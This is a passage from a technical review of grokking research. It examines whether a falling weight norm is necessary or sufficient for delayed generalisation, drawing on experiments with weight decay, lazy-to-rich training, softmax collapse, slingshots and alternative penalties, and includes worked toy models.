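Fan and colleagues also report that a network trained on 2,000 images with a weight decay of 0.005 did not generalise within 100,000 steps, while one with a decay of 0.01 grokked. If weight decay worked as in AdamW, decay alone would have reduced the weights from 8 times the standard size to about 4.9 times in the failed run and about 2.9 times in the successful one. The failed run may have needed longer. But with 5,000 images, a network with the same decay of 0.005 generalised without any delay, so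 the norm probably fell by a similar amount in a run that generalised and one that didn't.

In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) deliberately matched norms. They trained an MLP on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, then removed the smallest weights (60% by default). They reset the surviving weights to their original random values and retrained this sparse subnetwork, which they call a "grokked ticket". Its test accuracy rose at nearly the same time as the original network's training accuracy, so the delay in generalisation almost disappeared.

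Removing weights also lowers the norm, which could have explained the speed-up. To check, Minegishi and colleagues took the full network and multiplied all its initial weights by

$$r = \frac{\|W_0 \odot m\|}{\|W_0\|},$$

where W₀ is the initial weights and m is the mask that keeps the ticket's weights and sets the others to zero. This gave a dense network with the same starting norm as the ticket. They made one version with a matching L2 norm and another with a matching L1 norm. The ticket generalised much faster than both, and the dense networks gained no speed from their lower starting norm.

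This shows that the starting norm doesn't explain the ticket's speed. The L2 norm fell in all these networks, to similar final values, as their test accuracy rose, so none of them is an example of the norm falling without generalisation. The ticket also had an advantage, since its mask came from a network that had already solved the task. Tickets taken before the original network generalised, at around 25,000 epochs, did not fully generalise when retrained. If weight decay lowered their norms as well, they are further counterexamples to sufficiency.

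A stricter comparison matches the norm throughout training. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) does this for networks trained with an added objective that encourages representations suited to the task. The objective made some networks generalise much sooner, while raising their norms from about 50 to between 105 and 150. When ordinary networks with the same initial weights and data had to follow the same norms epoch by epoch, none of the 15 generalised. Because these norms were inflated, the experiment doesn't test whether a falling norm is sufficient. The same method could test that by using norm curves from runs that grokked. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* also used a norm-matched control and likewise concluded that the norm is not the immediate signal of generalisation.

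### Can extra conditions rescue the claim?

A defender can reply that a falling norm is sufficient for generalisation only when the network has enough data, keeps fitting its training examples and has a suitable architecture. Tan and Huang's theorem also requires test examples to lie close to training examples. The training-fit condition is reasonable, and it is easy to check because training accuracy can be measured at every step. It rules out the runs with excessive weight decay.

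"Enough data" is harder to define. If it means enough for the network to generalise, the claim becomes circular. Varma and colleagues' method avoids this by using other runs to estimate the dataset size above which the generalising solution has a smaller norm than the memorising one. The claim then depends on the generalising solution having the smaller norm, and the amount of data matters only because it affects this. In the sparse recovery task, 30 measurements are enough under an L1 penalty but not under weight decay.

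The only general way to tell whether an architecture is suitable is to train it and see whether it groks. Even then, runs with the same settings can differ. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* trained five two-layer networks that differed only in their random seed, and all five had memorised by step 2,000. Three grokked by step 34,000, one took 212,000 steps, and one had not reached 99% test accuracy by step 400,000. Unopposed weight decay would have shrunk the weights more than a thousandfold by then, so slow drift is unlikely to explain the last network's result. That network may have stopped just short of the threshold, though, since another network with these settings levelled off at only 99.35%.

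With the conditions added, the claim is that a network will generalise if small-norm solutions that fit the training data generalise and training reaches one of them. This is almost true by definition, but the premise that small-norm solutions generalise is a substantive fact about modular addition. Mohamadi and colleagues proved it for one type of network, and it helps explain why weight decay works on that task. A falling norm is still not a reliable signal, because the curve alone doesn't show whether the premise holds or how much further the norm has to fall.

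### How often would the signal be wrong?

Papers seldom show norm curves for runs that fail to generalise, so the share of these runs in which the norm falls (the false-alarm rate) is poorly known.

Let g be the share of runs that grok, s the share of those in which the norm falls, and f the false-alarm rate. The chance that grokking follows a fall is then

$$\frac{sg}{sg + f(1-g)}.$$

In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, 297 of 356 completed runs generalised, so g is about 83%. The norm fell in all 14 tracked runs with a real delay, which suggests that s is close to 1, although with so few runs it could be as low as about 80%. The paper gives no value for f. The success rate also depended on weight decay. Nearly all configurations grokked at 1 or above, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Taking s as 1, and 60% as the success rate at the lower setting, gives these chances:

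| Failed runs in which the norm falls | All runs | Weight decay of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 91% | 75% |
| All | 83% | 60% |

If the norm falls in every failed run too, seeing it fall doesn't change the chance of grokking. The signal would still look accurate if most runs succeeded.

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the average norm after memorisation fell by about 10% in the ten runs that failed to grok with a weight decay of 0.01, and by about 62% in the ten that grokked with 0.1. Predicting grokking from the first small fall would probably have been wrong for most of the failed runs, while a threshold of 50% would have separated the two groups. But the failed runs might have grokked with more training, so whether those predictions count as wrong depends on how long the observer is prepared to wait.

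## Can a network grok while its norm rises?

Several networks have grokked while their weight norm rose, so a falling norm isn't necessary for grokking in general. The best examples come from training without weight decay, on the same kinds of tasks where grokking was first linked to norm decline. Some published counterexamples are weaker. In some, the network has help from another network that has already generalised, and in one, the total norm may rise while the weights that matter shrink.

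### Two tasks without weight decay

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on addition modulo 23. They trained on 90% of the pairs with squared-error loss and plain gradient descent, without weight decay. The network fitted its training data first and generalised later, and its norm increased during training. They saw the same curves with other moduli between 13 and 31.

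The test set is small, with only 53 of the 529 pairs in addition modulo 23. For about 86% of the test pairs a + b, a random training set also contains the mirror image, b + a. A network that memorised its training pairs and learned only that order doesn't matter would therefore get most of the test pairs right without being able to add. But the large training fraction doesn't explain the delay, because more training data usually shortens it.

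Their other counterexample is a regression task, where the network predicts a number instead of choosing an answer. Each input x is a list of D random numbers, and the target depends only on how far x points in one hidden direction β\*:

$$y(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta_* \cdot x)^2.$$

The network averages the outputs of N units, and training adjusts each unit's weights w_i:

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[w_i\cdot x + \frac{\epsilon}{2}(w_i\cdot x)^2\right].$$

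The constant α scales the whole output, and ε sets how strongly the units respond to squares, which the task requires. Kumar and colleagues again used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the norm rose here too. The training loss fell early. The test loss first rose and then fell late, as the weights began to line up with β\* after about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs.

In this model one can work out why. Their appendix recommends subtracting the network's initial output from its predictions, and describes doing so in the experiments. The trained weights then have to add the whole target to what was there at the start. In a wide network with standard initial weights, a perfect solution satisfies

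$$\frac{\|W_{\text{final}}\|^2}{\|W_0\|^2} = 1 + \frac{\|\beta_*\|^2}{\alpha\,\epsilon\,D},$$

which is always greater than 1. No network could solve this task perfectly and end with a smaller norm than it started with. Without the subtraction, the 1 on the right disappears, and the norm has to fall if αε is larger than ‖β\*‖²/D. So a detail of how the output is defined can decide whether the norm rises or falls, on a task that is otherwise the same.

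### From lazy to rich training

Kumar and colleagues explain the delay without the norm. They start from a known result about networks whose weights move only a little during training. Such a network behaves almost like its linear approximation around the initial weights w₀:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

This is still a complicated function of the input, but it is linear in the weights. In lazy training, the gradient at w₀ is a fixed set of features, and the network learns only how to combine them. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the gradient, so the network learns new features.

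On this account, a network groks if it first fits the training data with its initial features, which suit the task poorly, and only later learns better ones. In the regression task, the initial features strongly favour linear functions of the input. The network therefore starts by fitting a linear function to the training data, which raises the test loss because the target has no linear part. Learning the target with the initial features would take roughly D² training examples, while a network that learns features needs closer to D. If the training set is between those sizes, the network can generalise only by changing its features.

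The runs fit this prediction. With 50 training examples the network failed to generalise, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the test loss followed the training loss.

The initial features also affect whether a network groks. Kumar and colleagues measured their alignment with the task, which is high if inputs that the untrained network treats as similar have similar labels. To change the alignment without changing the network or its inputs, they replaced the labels with patterns that are easier or harder to fit with the initial features. The network generalised at once on the easiest pattern, grokked on the 70th and never generalised on the 100th. In another experiment, they added a small part of the known solution to the initial weights of the regression network, and the early rise in test loss disappeared.

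### Why a large initial norm would matter

The output scale α controls how lazy the training is. When α is large, a small change in the weights changes the output by the required amount, so the features barely change. A smaller α requires larger weight changes, and the features change from the start. In the regression task, raising α lengthened the grokking delay, and lowering α removed it.

Multiplying the initial weights by a constant σ has the same effect. In the two-layer network, the final test loss and the relative movement of the weights depended on σ²α, so doubling the initial weights was equivalent to quadrupling α. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a large initial norm delays generalisation because it makes training lazy. *Omnigrok* had instead attributed the delay to the distance from solutions of smaller norm.

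To separate the two explanations, they took the MNIST setup with enlarged initial weights and changed only the laziness. The delay vanished at α = 0.0001, although the initial norm was as large as before. It also vanished in the student–teacher task from *Omnigrok*, and in the standard modular addition transformer at α = 0.15. If a large norm caused the delay directly, these networks should still have shown it.

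Weight decay can still bring about the change from lazy to rich training, because a network that starts with large weights becomes less lazy as they shrink. Kumar and colleagues suggest this but call the argument speculative. With α = 0.5, their transformer showed a long delay at a weight decay of 1 and none at 5. Raising α to 1.4 with weight decay still at 5 brought the delay back. On this view, a falling norm is one of several ways to leave lazy training, which would explain why it precedes grokking in some setups and is absent in others.

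### Objections to the lazy-to-rich account

It is doubtful that α alone removed the delay in the transformer. Scaling the output by α makes gradient descent change the output α² times as fast, because α enters once through the gradient and once through the output. Kumar and colleagues therefore divide the learning rate by α² to keep early training comparable. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) points out that this correction is valid only for squared error and plain gradient descent, whereas the transformer uses cross-entropy and AdamW.

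At α = 0.15, the correction would multiply the learning rate by about 44. In AdamW, this also multiplies the shrinkage from weight decay at each step by 44, and either change could speed up grokking by itself. When the 2026 paper kept the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed, and transformers with a smaller α grokked more slowly. This objection doesn't apply to the experiments with plain gradient descent and squared error, so the account is better supported there than for transformers.

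*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence against an abrupt switch. It measures how well a network's last hidden layer separates the possible answers, using the smallest number of dimensions to which one can randomly compress that layer and still expect to separate the answers with linear boundaries. This number falls as the features improve. The paper tracks it in MLPs and transformers on modular addition, composition of permutations and sparse parity.

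Between 20% and 80% of the measure's total fall on training data, and between 5% and 50% of its fall on test data, came before test accuracy jumped, so features were already changing by then. Chou and colleagues conclude that features improve slowly from early on, while the final layer adapts faster and in a way that favours the training examples. Nanda and colleagues likewise found in 2023 that the rotation method forms gradually.

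Kumar and colleagues found that the loss of their modular addition transformer departed from that of its linear approximation early in training, yet the network still grokked. They say that the lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient but not necessary for delayed generalisation. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* cites several models with fixed features that generalise late, so the delay doesn't require features to change.

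These objections concern how to explain the delay. Even if they are right, a run that groks while its norm rises is still a counterexample to the claim that the norm must fall.

### Rising norms on MNIST

Norm decline looks most important in the MNIST setup with enlarged initial weights. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, set out to make the norm rise in this setup. He trained the usual three-layer network on 1,000 images, with initial weights eight times the standard size and a weight decay of 0.01. To the loss he added a term that rewards large weights:

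$$L' = L - \delta\sum_w w^2.$$

After trying several values by hand, he found that the network grokked with δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ while its norm kept rising. He concluded that the norm does not explain grokking on this task. (The paper describes the loss as cross-entropy, but its list of settings gives squared error.)

Such a small δ can overcome a weight decay of 0.01, probably because Adam enlarges small gradients. The added term gives a weight w a gradient of −4 × 10⁻¹⁰ w. Adam divides this by the typical size of that weight's gradients plus a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default. For a weight that the training data never affects, such as one attached to a pixel that is zero in every training image, the scaled gradient is about −0.04w. The added term therefore enlarges the weight four times as fast as weight decay shrinks it. With Golechha's learning rate of 0.001, such a weight could grow nearly twentyfold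 in 100,000 steps.

For a weight whose gradients are typically larger than about 3 × 10⁻⁸, weight decay is stronger than the reward. The total norm could therefore rise because idle weights grow, while the weights that determine the network's answers shrink as they do in an ordinary run. Golechha's experiment is good evidence that the total norm doesn't have to fall, but weaker evidence about the norm of the weights that determine the answers. Plotting the norms of the two groups separately would show whether they moved in opposite directions.

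A later experiment avoids this problem. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained the same kind of network on 1,000 images, again with initial weights eight times the standard size, but without weight decay or any reward for large weights. Training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Test accuracy rose quickly after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around a million. The norm increased, and idle weights can't be responsible because, under these settings, a weight that has never had a gradient doesn't move.

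This is the best counterexample on MNIST. The delay is long, and the network generalised without first losing the excess norm it started with. Prakash and Martin then kept training the network to ten million steps. Test accuracy fell to about 50%, although training accuracy stayed perfect and the norm stayed large. In a comparison run with a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell only slightly late in training. Weight decay was not needed for grokking here, but it may help a network maintain its test accuracy afterwards.

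*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent Toward the Rich Learning Regime* (Jiang, Voronin and colleagues, 2026) compares three optimisers on a two-layer network in the MNIST setup: AdamW, Adam without weight decay, and the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which uses the curvature of the loss to rescale each step. Depending on the optimiser, the norm rose, fell or stayed about the same, and the network grokked in each case. Because the three runs share a task and an initial scale, it is hard to argue that the direction of the norm decides whether this network groks.

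All of these results come from an unusual setup. Chou and colleagues note that the network reaches only about 80% test accuracy on a task where a much simpler classifier can reach nearly 98%. The hidden features also get worse before test accuracy jumps. They regard the delay as an artefact of how the final layer adapts to features that training has damaged. That would make MNIST a poor guide to whether the norm must fall for grokking to occur elsewhere.

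### Does faster lazy training shorten the delay?

Jiang and colleagues also used Levenberg–Marquardt to test the lazy-to-rich account. In lazy training under plain gradient descent, each component of the error shrinks at its own rate κ, and the slowest components can take thousands of times longer than the fastest. Levenberg–Marquardt changes the rate to

$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\mu},$$

where μ is a small constant. Every component with κ well above μ then shrinks at nearly the same speed. If networks grok late because they spend a long time in lazy training, this should shorten the delay.

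In modular addition and in the regression task from 2023, a larger α lengthened the delay under ordinary gradient descent but made little difference under Levenberg–Marquardt. On MNIST, Levenberg–Marquardt also shortened the delay, but final test accuracy was lower. When Jiang and colleagues switched to AdamW after 2,000 steps, the network recovered the lost accuracy.

They interpret this as strong evidence for the lazy-to-rich account. But they also say that networks trained with these methods tend to stay close to the lazy solution. The earlier part of the improvement might therefore need no new features, and only the part recovered after the switch may depend on them. The experiment is clearer evidence that slow error components cause much of the delay than it is of a change in features.

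### Students of a network that has already grokked

*When Data Falls Short* reports rising weight norms in transformers trained on modular arithmetic. A teacher network first grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113 using 35% of the pairs. A student with the same architecture then learned the same operation modulo 107 through distillation, meaning that part of its loss measured how far its output probabilities were from the teacher's. Some students used AdamW with a weight decay of 1, and others used Adam with no weight decay.

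Without weight decay, the student's norm rose continuously for both operations, and the student still generalised. It generalised even with 20% of the pairs, where networks without a teacher failed to generalise within 30,000 steps under either optimiser. The paper concludes that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is fundamental to grokking.

These runs show that a transformer can reach a generalising solution as its norm rises, but they are less convincing as examples of grokking. The teacher had already learned modular arithmetic and passed on information that isn't in the student's training labels. Distillation also made the students generalise much sooner, which the paper presents as a benefit, but this leaves less of the delay between memorising and generalising that defines grokking.

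In the comparison runs, which used 30% of the pairs and no teacher, networks trained with AdamW grokked, but those trained with Adam alone had not done so after 15,000 steps. We therefore can't tell from the distilled students whether a transformer would have grokked from the data alone with a rising norm. The Adam runs may have been too short. In one of the modular arithmetic experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a two-layer transformer trained with Adam reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs without a teacher or weight decay.

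### Can regression grok without weight decay?

Boursier and colleagues, whose theorem describes a slow drift towards smaller norms, accept that networks can grok classification tasks without weight decay. They add that, to the best of their knowledge, this doesn't happen with regression tasks. Yet in the same passage they cite a paper by Kumar and colleagues, which reports a network that appears to grok a regression task without weight decay.

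The two positions are closer than they look. With squared error, the gradient is zero once a network fits every training example exactly, so its weights stop changing unless weight decay or some other influence moves them. In the addition model from *The Geometry of Grokking*, the gradient changes every weight by the same amount, so training without weight decay preserves any differences between them. If the weights start out unequal, the model fits its single training example but never learns to add.

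However, Kumar and colleagues say that their network memorises its training set imperfectly before it learns features. Its training loss is low but not zero, and the remaining loss can still change the weights.

A small example shows how long this can take. A linear model with two weights should learn to add two numbers, so the right weights are (1, 1). Its training inputs happen to be (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), while new inputs have two numbers of ordinary size. The training loss is

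$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w_1-1)^2 + 0.0001\,(w_2-1)^2\right].$$

Starting from zero weights, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, training goes as follows:

| Step | Training loss | Prediction for 1 + 1 | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70,000 | 0.00001 | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| 230,000 | 0.0000005 | 1.90 | 1.35 |

By step 100 the training loss has fallen by a factor of 10,000, but the model has learned almost nothing about the second number. The model needs more than 200,000 further steps to get close to the right answer, and the norm rises throughout. The features are fixed, so training doesn't change from lazy to rich either.

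How far the weights can still move depends on the training loss and on the shape of its surface. If the loss curves upwards by at least m in every direction that raises it, as it does in this example and near the solutions in Boursier's theorem, then gradient flow can move the weights by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2F}{m}}$$

from that point on. At step 100 the loss is 0.00005 and m is 0.0001, so the limit is 1, which is almost exactly the distance that w₂ still has to cover. If m were 1, the same training loss would leave room for a movement of only 0.01, and late generalisation would be practically impossible.

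So the dispute depends on what counts as fitting the training data. If the training loss must be essentially zero before the delay begins, Boursier and colleagues are right about ordinary gradient descent. Their theorem takes the limit as weight decay goes to zero, so the fast stage has time to finish, and all 230,000 steps in the table would belong to that stage. If a low training loss is enough, then Kumar and colleagues' network groks on their regression task, and so does this linear model.

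Regression has no natural cut-off for how close a prediction must be to count as correct. Kumar and colleagues warn that changing the cut-off can change the shape of an accuracy curve, so they judge grokking by the loss.

Their modular addition task is the better counterexample. It also uses squared error, but the network's answer is whichever output is largest. If the output for the correct answer is 0.3 instead of its target of 1, and the rest are zero, the network answers correctly, but the squared error is still 0.49, compared with 1 if every output were zero. Training accuracy can therefore reach 100% while a substantial gradient remains, and the network can then generalise without weight decay while its norm rises.

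## If weight decay is removed, what else can bring generalisation?

Kumar and colleagues used squared error to train their networks, which grokked without weight decay as their norms rose. Most grokking experiments use cross-entropy loss, for which the evidence looks contradictory. The transformer that Power and colleagues trained on division in 2022 generalised without weight decay, but Nanda and colleagues' standard modular addition transformer did not.

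Nanda and colleagues also tried two substitutes for weight decay, with three random seeds per setting. With dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, all three networks grokked whether the chance of switching off a unit was 0.2 or 0.5. With an L1 penalty, no network grokked at strengths of 1, 10 or 100. So dropout could replace weight decay even in the setup that seemed to need it. The remaining question is why the network with no regularisation got stuck.

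### How rounding can stop training

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace failures of this kind to the way computers round numbers. Cross-entropy relies on the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum. For a training example with correct answer y, the loss is

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{-(z_y - z_k)}\Big),$$

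where z_k is the logit for answer k. The exponentials shrink as the correct logit grows relative to the others. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so adding a small enough number to 1 gives exactly 1. In float32, a common number format, this happens once the correct logit leads all the others by about 16. The computed loss is then zero, and so is the part of the gradient that would raise the correct logit further. The limit is a lead of about 7 in the coarser float16 format and about 36 in the finer float64. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

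Logits get this large because a network that answers every training example correctly can lower its loss by scaling them up. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c^L, where L is the number of layers. Suppose a three-layer network of this kind answers an addition problem modulo 113 correctly, and the correct logit exceeds each of the other 112 by 12. The loss is about 0.0007. Raising every weight by 26% doubles the gap to 24 and cuts the loss to about 0.000000004, which comes out as zero in float32. The network's answers stay the same on both training and test pairs. Prieto and colleagues found that once their networks had fitted the training data, the updates pointed increasingly in the direction of the existing weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and the weights reached 0.9, where 1 means identical directions.

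To test the explanation, they trained MLPs with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With 40% of the pairs as training data, test accuracy never rose above chance. With larger training sets, it rose at first but stopped once the gradient for the correct answer had vanished for a large share of the training examples. Networks that calculated the softmax in float64 got further than those using float32, and float16 networks stopped improving sooner. Since only the number format differed, this is good evidence that rounding was the obstacle, although even float64 did not raise accuracy above chance with 40% of the pairs.

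Softmax collapse leaves small gradients on the wrong answers' logits, so learning could continue. Prieto and colleagues tested this by setting the gradient for the correct answers to zero from epoch 6,000 in a network that was generalising. The network stopped improving, much as the collapsed networks had.

### Two ways to keep learning without weight decay

Their first remedy, StableMax, changes the loss. It replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

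$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0, \\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the correct logit is z and all the others are −z. The ratio of each wrong answer's term to the correct answer's term is e^(−2z) under softmax and 1/(1+z)² under StableMax. In float32, rounding removes the wrong answers' terms from the sum once z reaches about 8 under softmax, or about 2,900 under StableMax.

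With StableMax and no regularisation, MLPs grokked on three standard tasks, including modular addition with 40% of the pairs, where softmax had failed. Their weight norms rose substantially. These networks are deeper than Kumar and colleagues' single-hidden-layer network and train on a smaller share of the pairs, so they are strong counterexamples to the claim that the norm must fall. Their output weights also concentrated on a few frequencies, as in the rotation method that Nanda's transformers learn. Prieto and colleagues call this check of the weights superficial, but it suggests that networks can learn the method without weight decay to remove the memorising components.

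StableMax does more than fix the rounding. It is equivalent to applying the ordinary softmax to compressed logits, with log(1 + z) in place of a positive z, so its gradients stay large where those of softmax would be tiny even in exact arithmetic. This alone could speed up generalisation. StableMax also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-classification test where collapse is not the main concern, from 69.3% with softmax to 65.9%. The comparison of number formats is therefore the better evidence about rounding. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence, prevented collapse but did not bring full generalisation, so avoiding collapse isn't always enough.

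The second remedy, ⊥Grad, keeps the softmax and changes the optimiser. At each step it removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights:

$$\nabla_{\perp} \mathcal{L} = \nabla \mathcal{L} - \frac{W \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}}{\|W\|^2}\, W.$$

The remaining gradient is at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras a plain gradient step gives

$$\|W_{t+1}\|^2 = \|W_t\|^2 + \eta^2 \|\nabla_{\perp}\mathcal{L}\|^2.$$

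The norm can't fall at any step, yet a transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. On modular addition, the AdamW version without weight decay generalised sooner than the best weight decay setting in the sweep. Training and test accuracy rose almost together in these runs, so they aren't examples of grokking. They show that a network can generalise without any norm decline, and that scaling up the logits accounts for much of the usual delay in generalisation.

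This also gives weight decay a different role, limiting the growth of logits. In one setup, the fall in the norm itself seems to have helped. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 200 MNIST images with cross-entropy and initial weights 100 times the standard size. Without weight decay, softmax collapse eventually affected every training example and learning stopped. With weight decay, the norm fell, some gradients returned and test accuracy improved.

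### The slow drift towards larger margins

In exact arithmetic, training with cross-entropy would keep improving the direction of the weights after the network had fitted its data. This improvement is measured by the normalised margin, which is the smallest lead of the correct logit over its rivals across the training set, divided by ‖W‖^L. Scaling all the weights leaves it unchanged. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* discusses earlier theorems showing that gradient descent without weight decay moves the direction of the weights towards a point that meets the basic conditions for a maximum of this margin. Meanwhile, the norm keeps growing. If solutions with large margins generalise, the network eventually will too.

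A model with two weights shows why this can take so long. It answers "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, and the correct rule is to answer "yes" whenever x₁ is positive. Its only training example is (1, 0), with the answer "yes", and its weights start at (0, 5). The loss is e^(−w₁), which behaves like cross-entropy once the model fits the example. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$w_1 = \ln(1+t), \qquad w_2 = 5,$$

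where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The second weight never changes because its input is zero in training. The model fits its example at once, but it answers correctly for (1, −4) only when w₁ exceeds 20, at a time of about 485 million. By then its norm has risen from 5 to 20.6.

With a weight decay of 0.001, the model gets the same input right at about time 1,340. Weight decay shrinks the useless second weight, while the loss keeps the first weight, w₁, near 5. The norm rises to about 6.4 and has fallen to 5.4 by the time the model succeeds, much as it rises and falls in the standard transformer. Without weight decay, a float32 softmax would stop the model from learning once w₁ reached about 16, so it would never get the input right.

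*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* reports an experiment that followed this drift in a real network, a two-layer ReLU MLP with 1,024 hidden units. The network learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the pairs, with cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. With a constant learning rate, the loss soon fell too slowly to be useful, so the researchers divided the learning rate by the current loss, which raised it as the gradient shrank. Training time is the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

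Without weight decay, test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% between times 10^100 and 10^10,000. With a weight decay of 0.0001 and a constant learning rate of 0.002, the same kind of network generalised after about ten million steps, or a time of roughly 20,000 (steps multiplied by learning rate). At that learning rate, the network without weight decay would have needed more than 10^102 steps before its test accuracy began to rise.

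Rounding would normally end such a run much earlier. The loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, so at a time of 10^100 the correct logit leads by around 230, more than six times the lead at which an ordinary float64 softmax gives a loss of zero. The drift can bring generalisation without norm decline, but in practice plain gradient descent can't continue it far enough. The drift alone can't explain the 2022 division run, because that network generalised within a million steps.

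### Slingshots

Power and colleagues used an Adam-type optimiser. Adam divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so it can keep changing the weights late in training, when gradients are tiny, but it can also become unstable. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, attributed grokking without regularisation to this instability.

Thilak and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with Adam and no weight decay, following the 2022 setup. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, and test accuracy began to improve after step 100,000. After memorisation, the norm of the last layer grew rapidly, then levelled off as the training loss spiked, and the cycle repeated. Features in the earlier layers changed little while the norm grew and quickly when it stopped growing. They call each cycle a slingshot, and report that without regularisation,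 grokking happened almost exclusively at the onset of one. Test accuracy therefore jumped as the last layer's norm stopped growing, without a long decline in the norm beforehand.

Thilak and colleagues' explanation involves ε, the small constant in the denominator of Adam's step. For a simple bowl-shaped loss and a simplified version of Adam, they show that training is certain to converge if the curvature is below 2ε/η, where η is the learning rate. With an ε of 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate of 0.001, that limit is 0.00002, compared with 2/η, or 2,000, for plain gradient descent. They suggest that the norm grows until the curvature is too high for Adam's steps, which then push the weights into a different region. In their measurements, the curvature along the path peaked briefly whenever the norm levelled off.

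A larger ε should therefore prevent slingshots. In the experiments, raising ε made slingshots rarer and delayed grokking. At ε = 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the slingshots, though, because ε also limits how well Adam responds to small gradients. If a weight's gradient is steady at 10⁻⁹, Adam's step is about 900 times smaller with an ε of 10⁻⁵ than with 10⁻⁸. The network may have failed because its weights had almost stopped changing. Prieto and colleagues likewise found that too large an ε could stop learning before softmax collapse did.

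Slingshots can't be the general cause of grokking. Thilak and colleagues saw no slingshots with plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, yet Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked under plain gradient descent. Many of the one-layer transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay also grokked without slingshots.

Slingshots may still be how some networks trained with Adam escape softmax collapse. Nanda and colleagues produced them in a one-layer transformer by calculating the loss less precisely, so that many gradients rounded to zero. Prieto and colleagues propose that zero gradients shrink Adam's running estimate of the gradient size, so that the next nonzero gradient causes an oversized step, which can move the network out of collapse. They leave this as an open question. If they are right, small differences in precision or in ε could determine whether a network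 without weight decay groks or stays stuck.

### Other penalties

A penalty on something other than the L2 norm can also replace weight decay. Notsawo and colleagues trained an MLP on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 97, penalising the L2, L1 or nuclear norm. The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, and penalising it favours matrices built from few patterns. The network grokked with each penalty. Under the L1 penalty, the L2 norm did not fall steadily after memorisation and grew even as the network generalised.

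Their theorem covers a training loss plus a penalty h multiplied by a small strength β. It assumes that the network can fit its data without moving far from its initial weights. Once it has done so, the number of further steps needed to bring h close to its lowest value among the solutions that fit is

$$\Delta t = \frac{d^2}{\eta\,\beta\,\tau},$$

where d is the distance to the nearest weights that minimise the loss and penalty together, and τ sets how close h must come. Halving the learning rate or the penalty strength therefore doubles the delay, whatever the penalty measures. This is the same inverse relation as for weight decay. The theorem says only when the penalty becomes small. Whether the network then generalises depends on the task.

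A model with two weights makes the process concrete. It predicts a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, and the true weights are (1, 0). The only training example has inputs (2, 1) and target 2, so any weights with 2a₁ + a₂ = 2 fit it. Starting from zero, with a learning rate of 0.1 and an L1 penalty of strength 0.00001, training goes as follows:

| Step | Weights | L1 norm | L2 norm | Prediction for inputs (1, 3), where 1 is correct |
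|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.0 |
| 500,000 | (0.9, 0.2) | 1.1 | 0.92 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | (1.0, 0.0) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The model fits its example within 20 steps. The L1 penalty then moves the weights along the line of solutions, and the model reaches the right answer after 1/(ηβ) steps, which is a million here. The L2 norm rises throughout this second stage. Weight decay of the same small strength would leave the model near (0.8, 0.4), the solution with the smallest L2 norm, and its predictions would stay wrong.

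Notsawo and colleagues saw the same thing at a larger scale in the sparse recovery task, using the same learning rate and penalty strength as in the table. The training error fell to about 10⁻⁶ long before the error in the recovered list dropped. They saw a similar delay with a nuclear norm penalty when the model had to complete a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2 from 70 of its entries.

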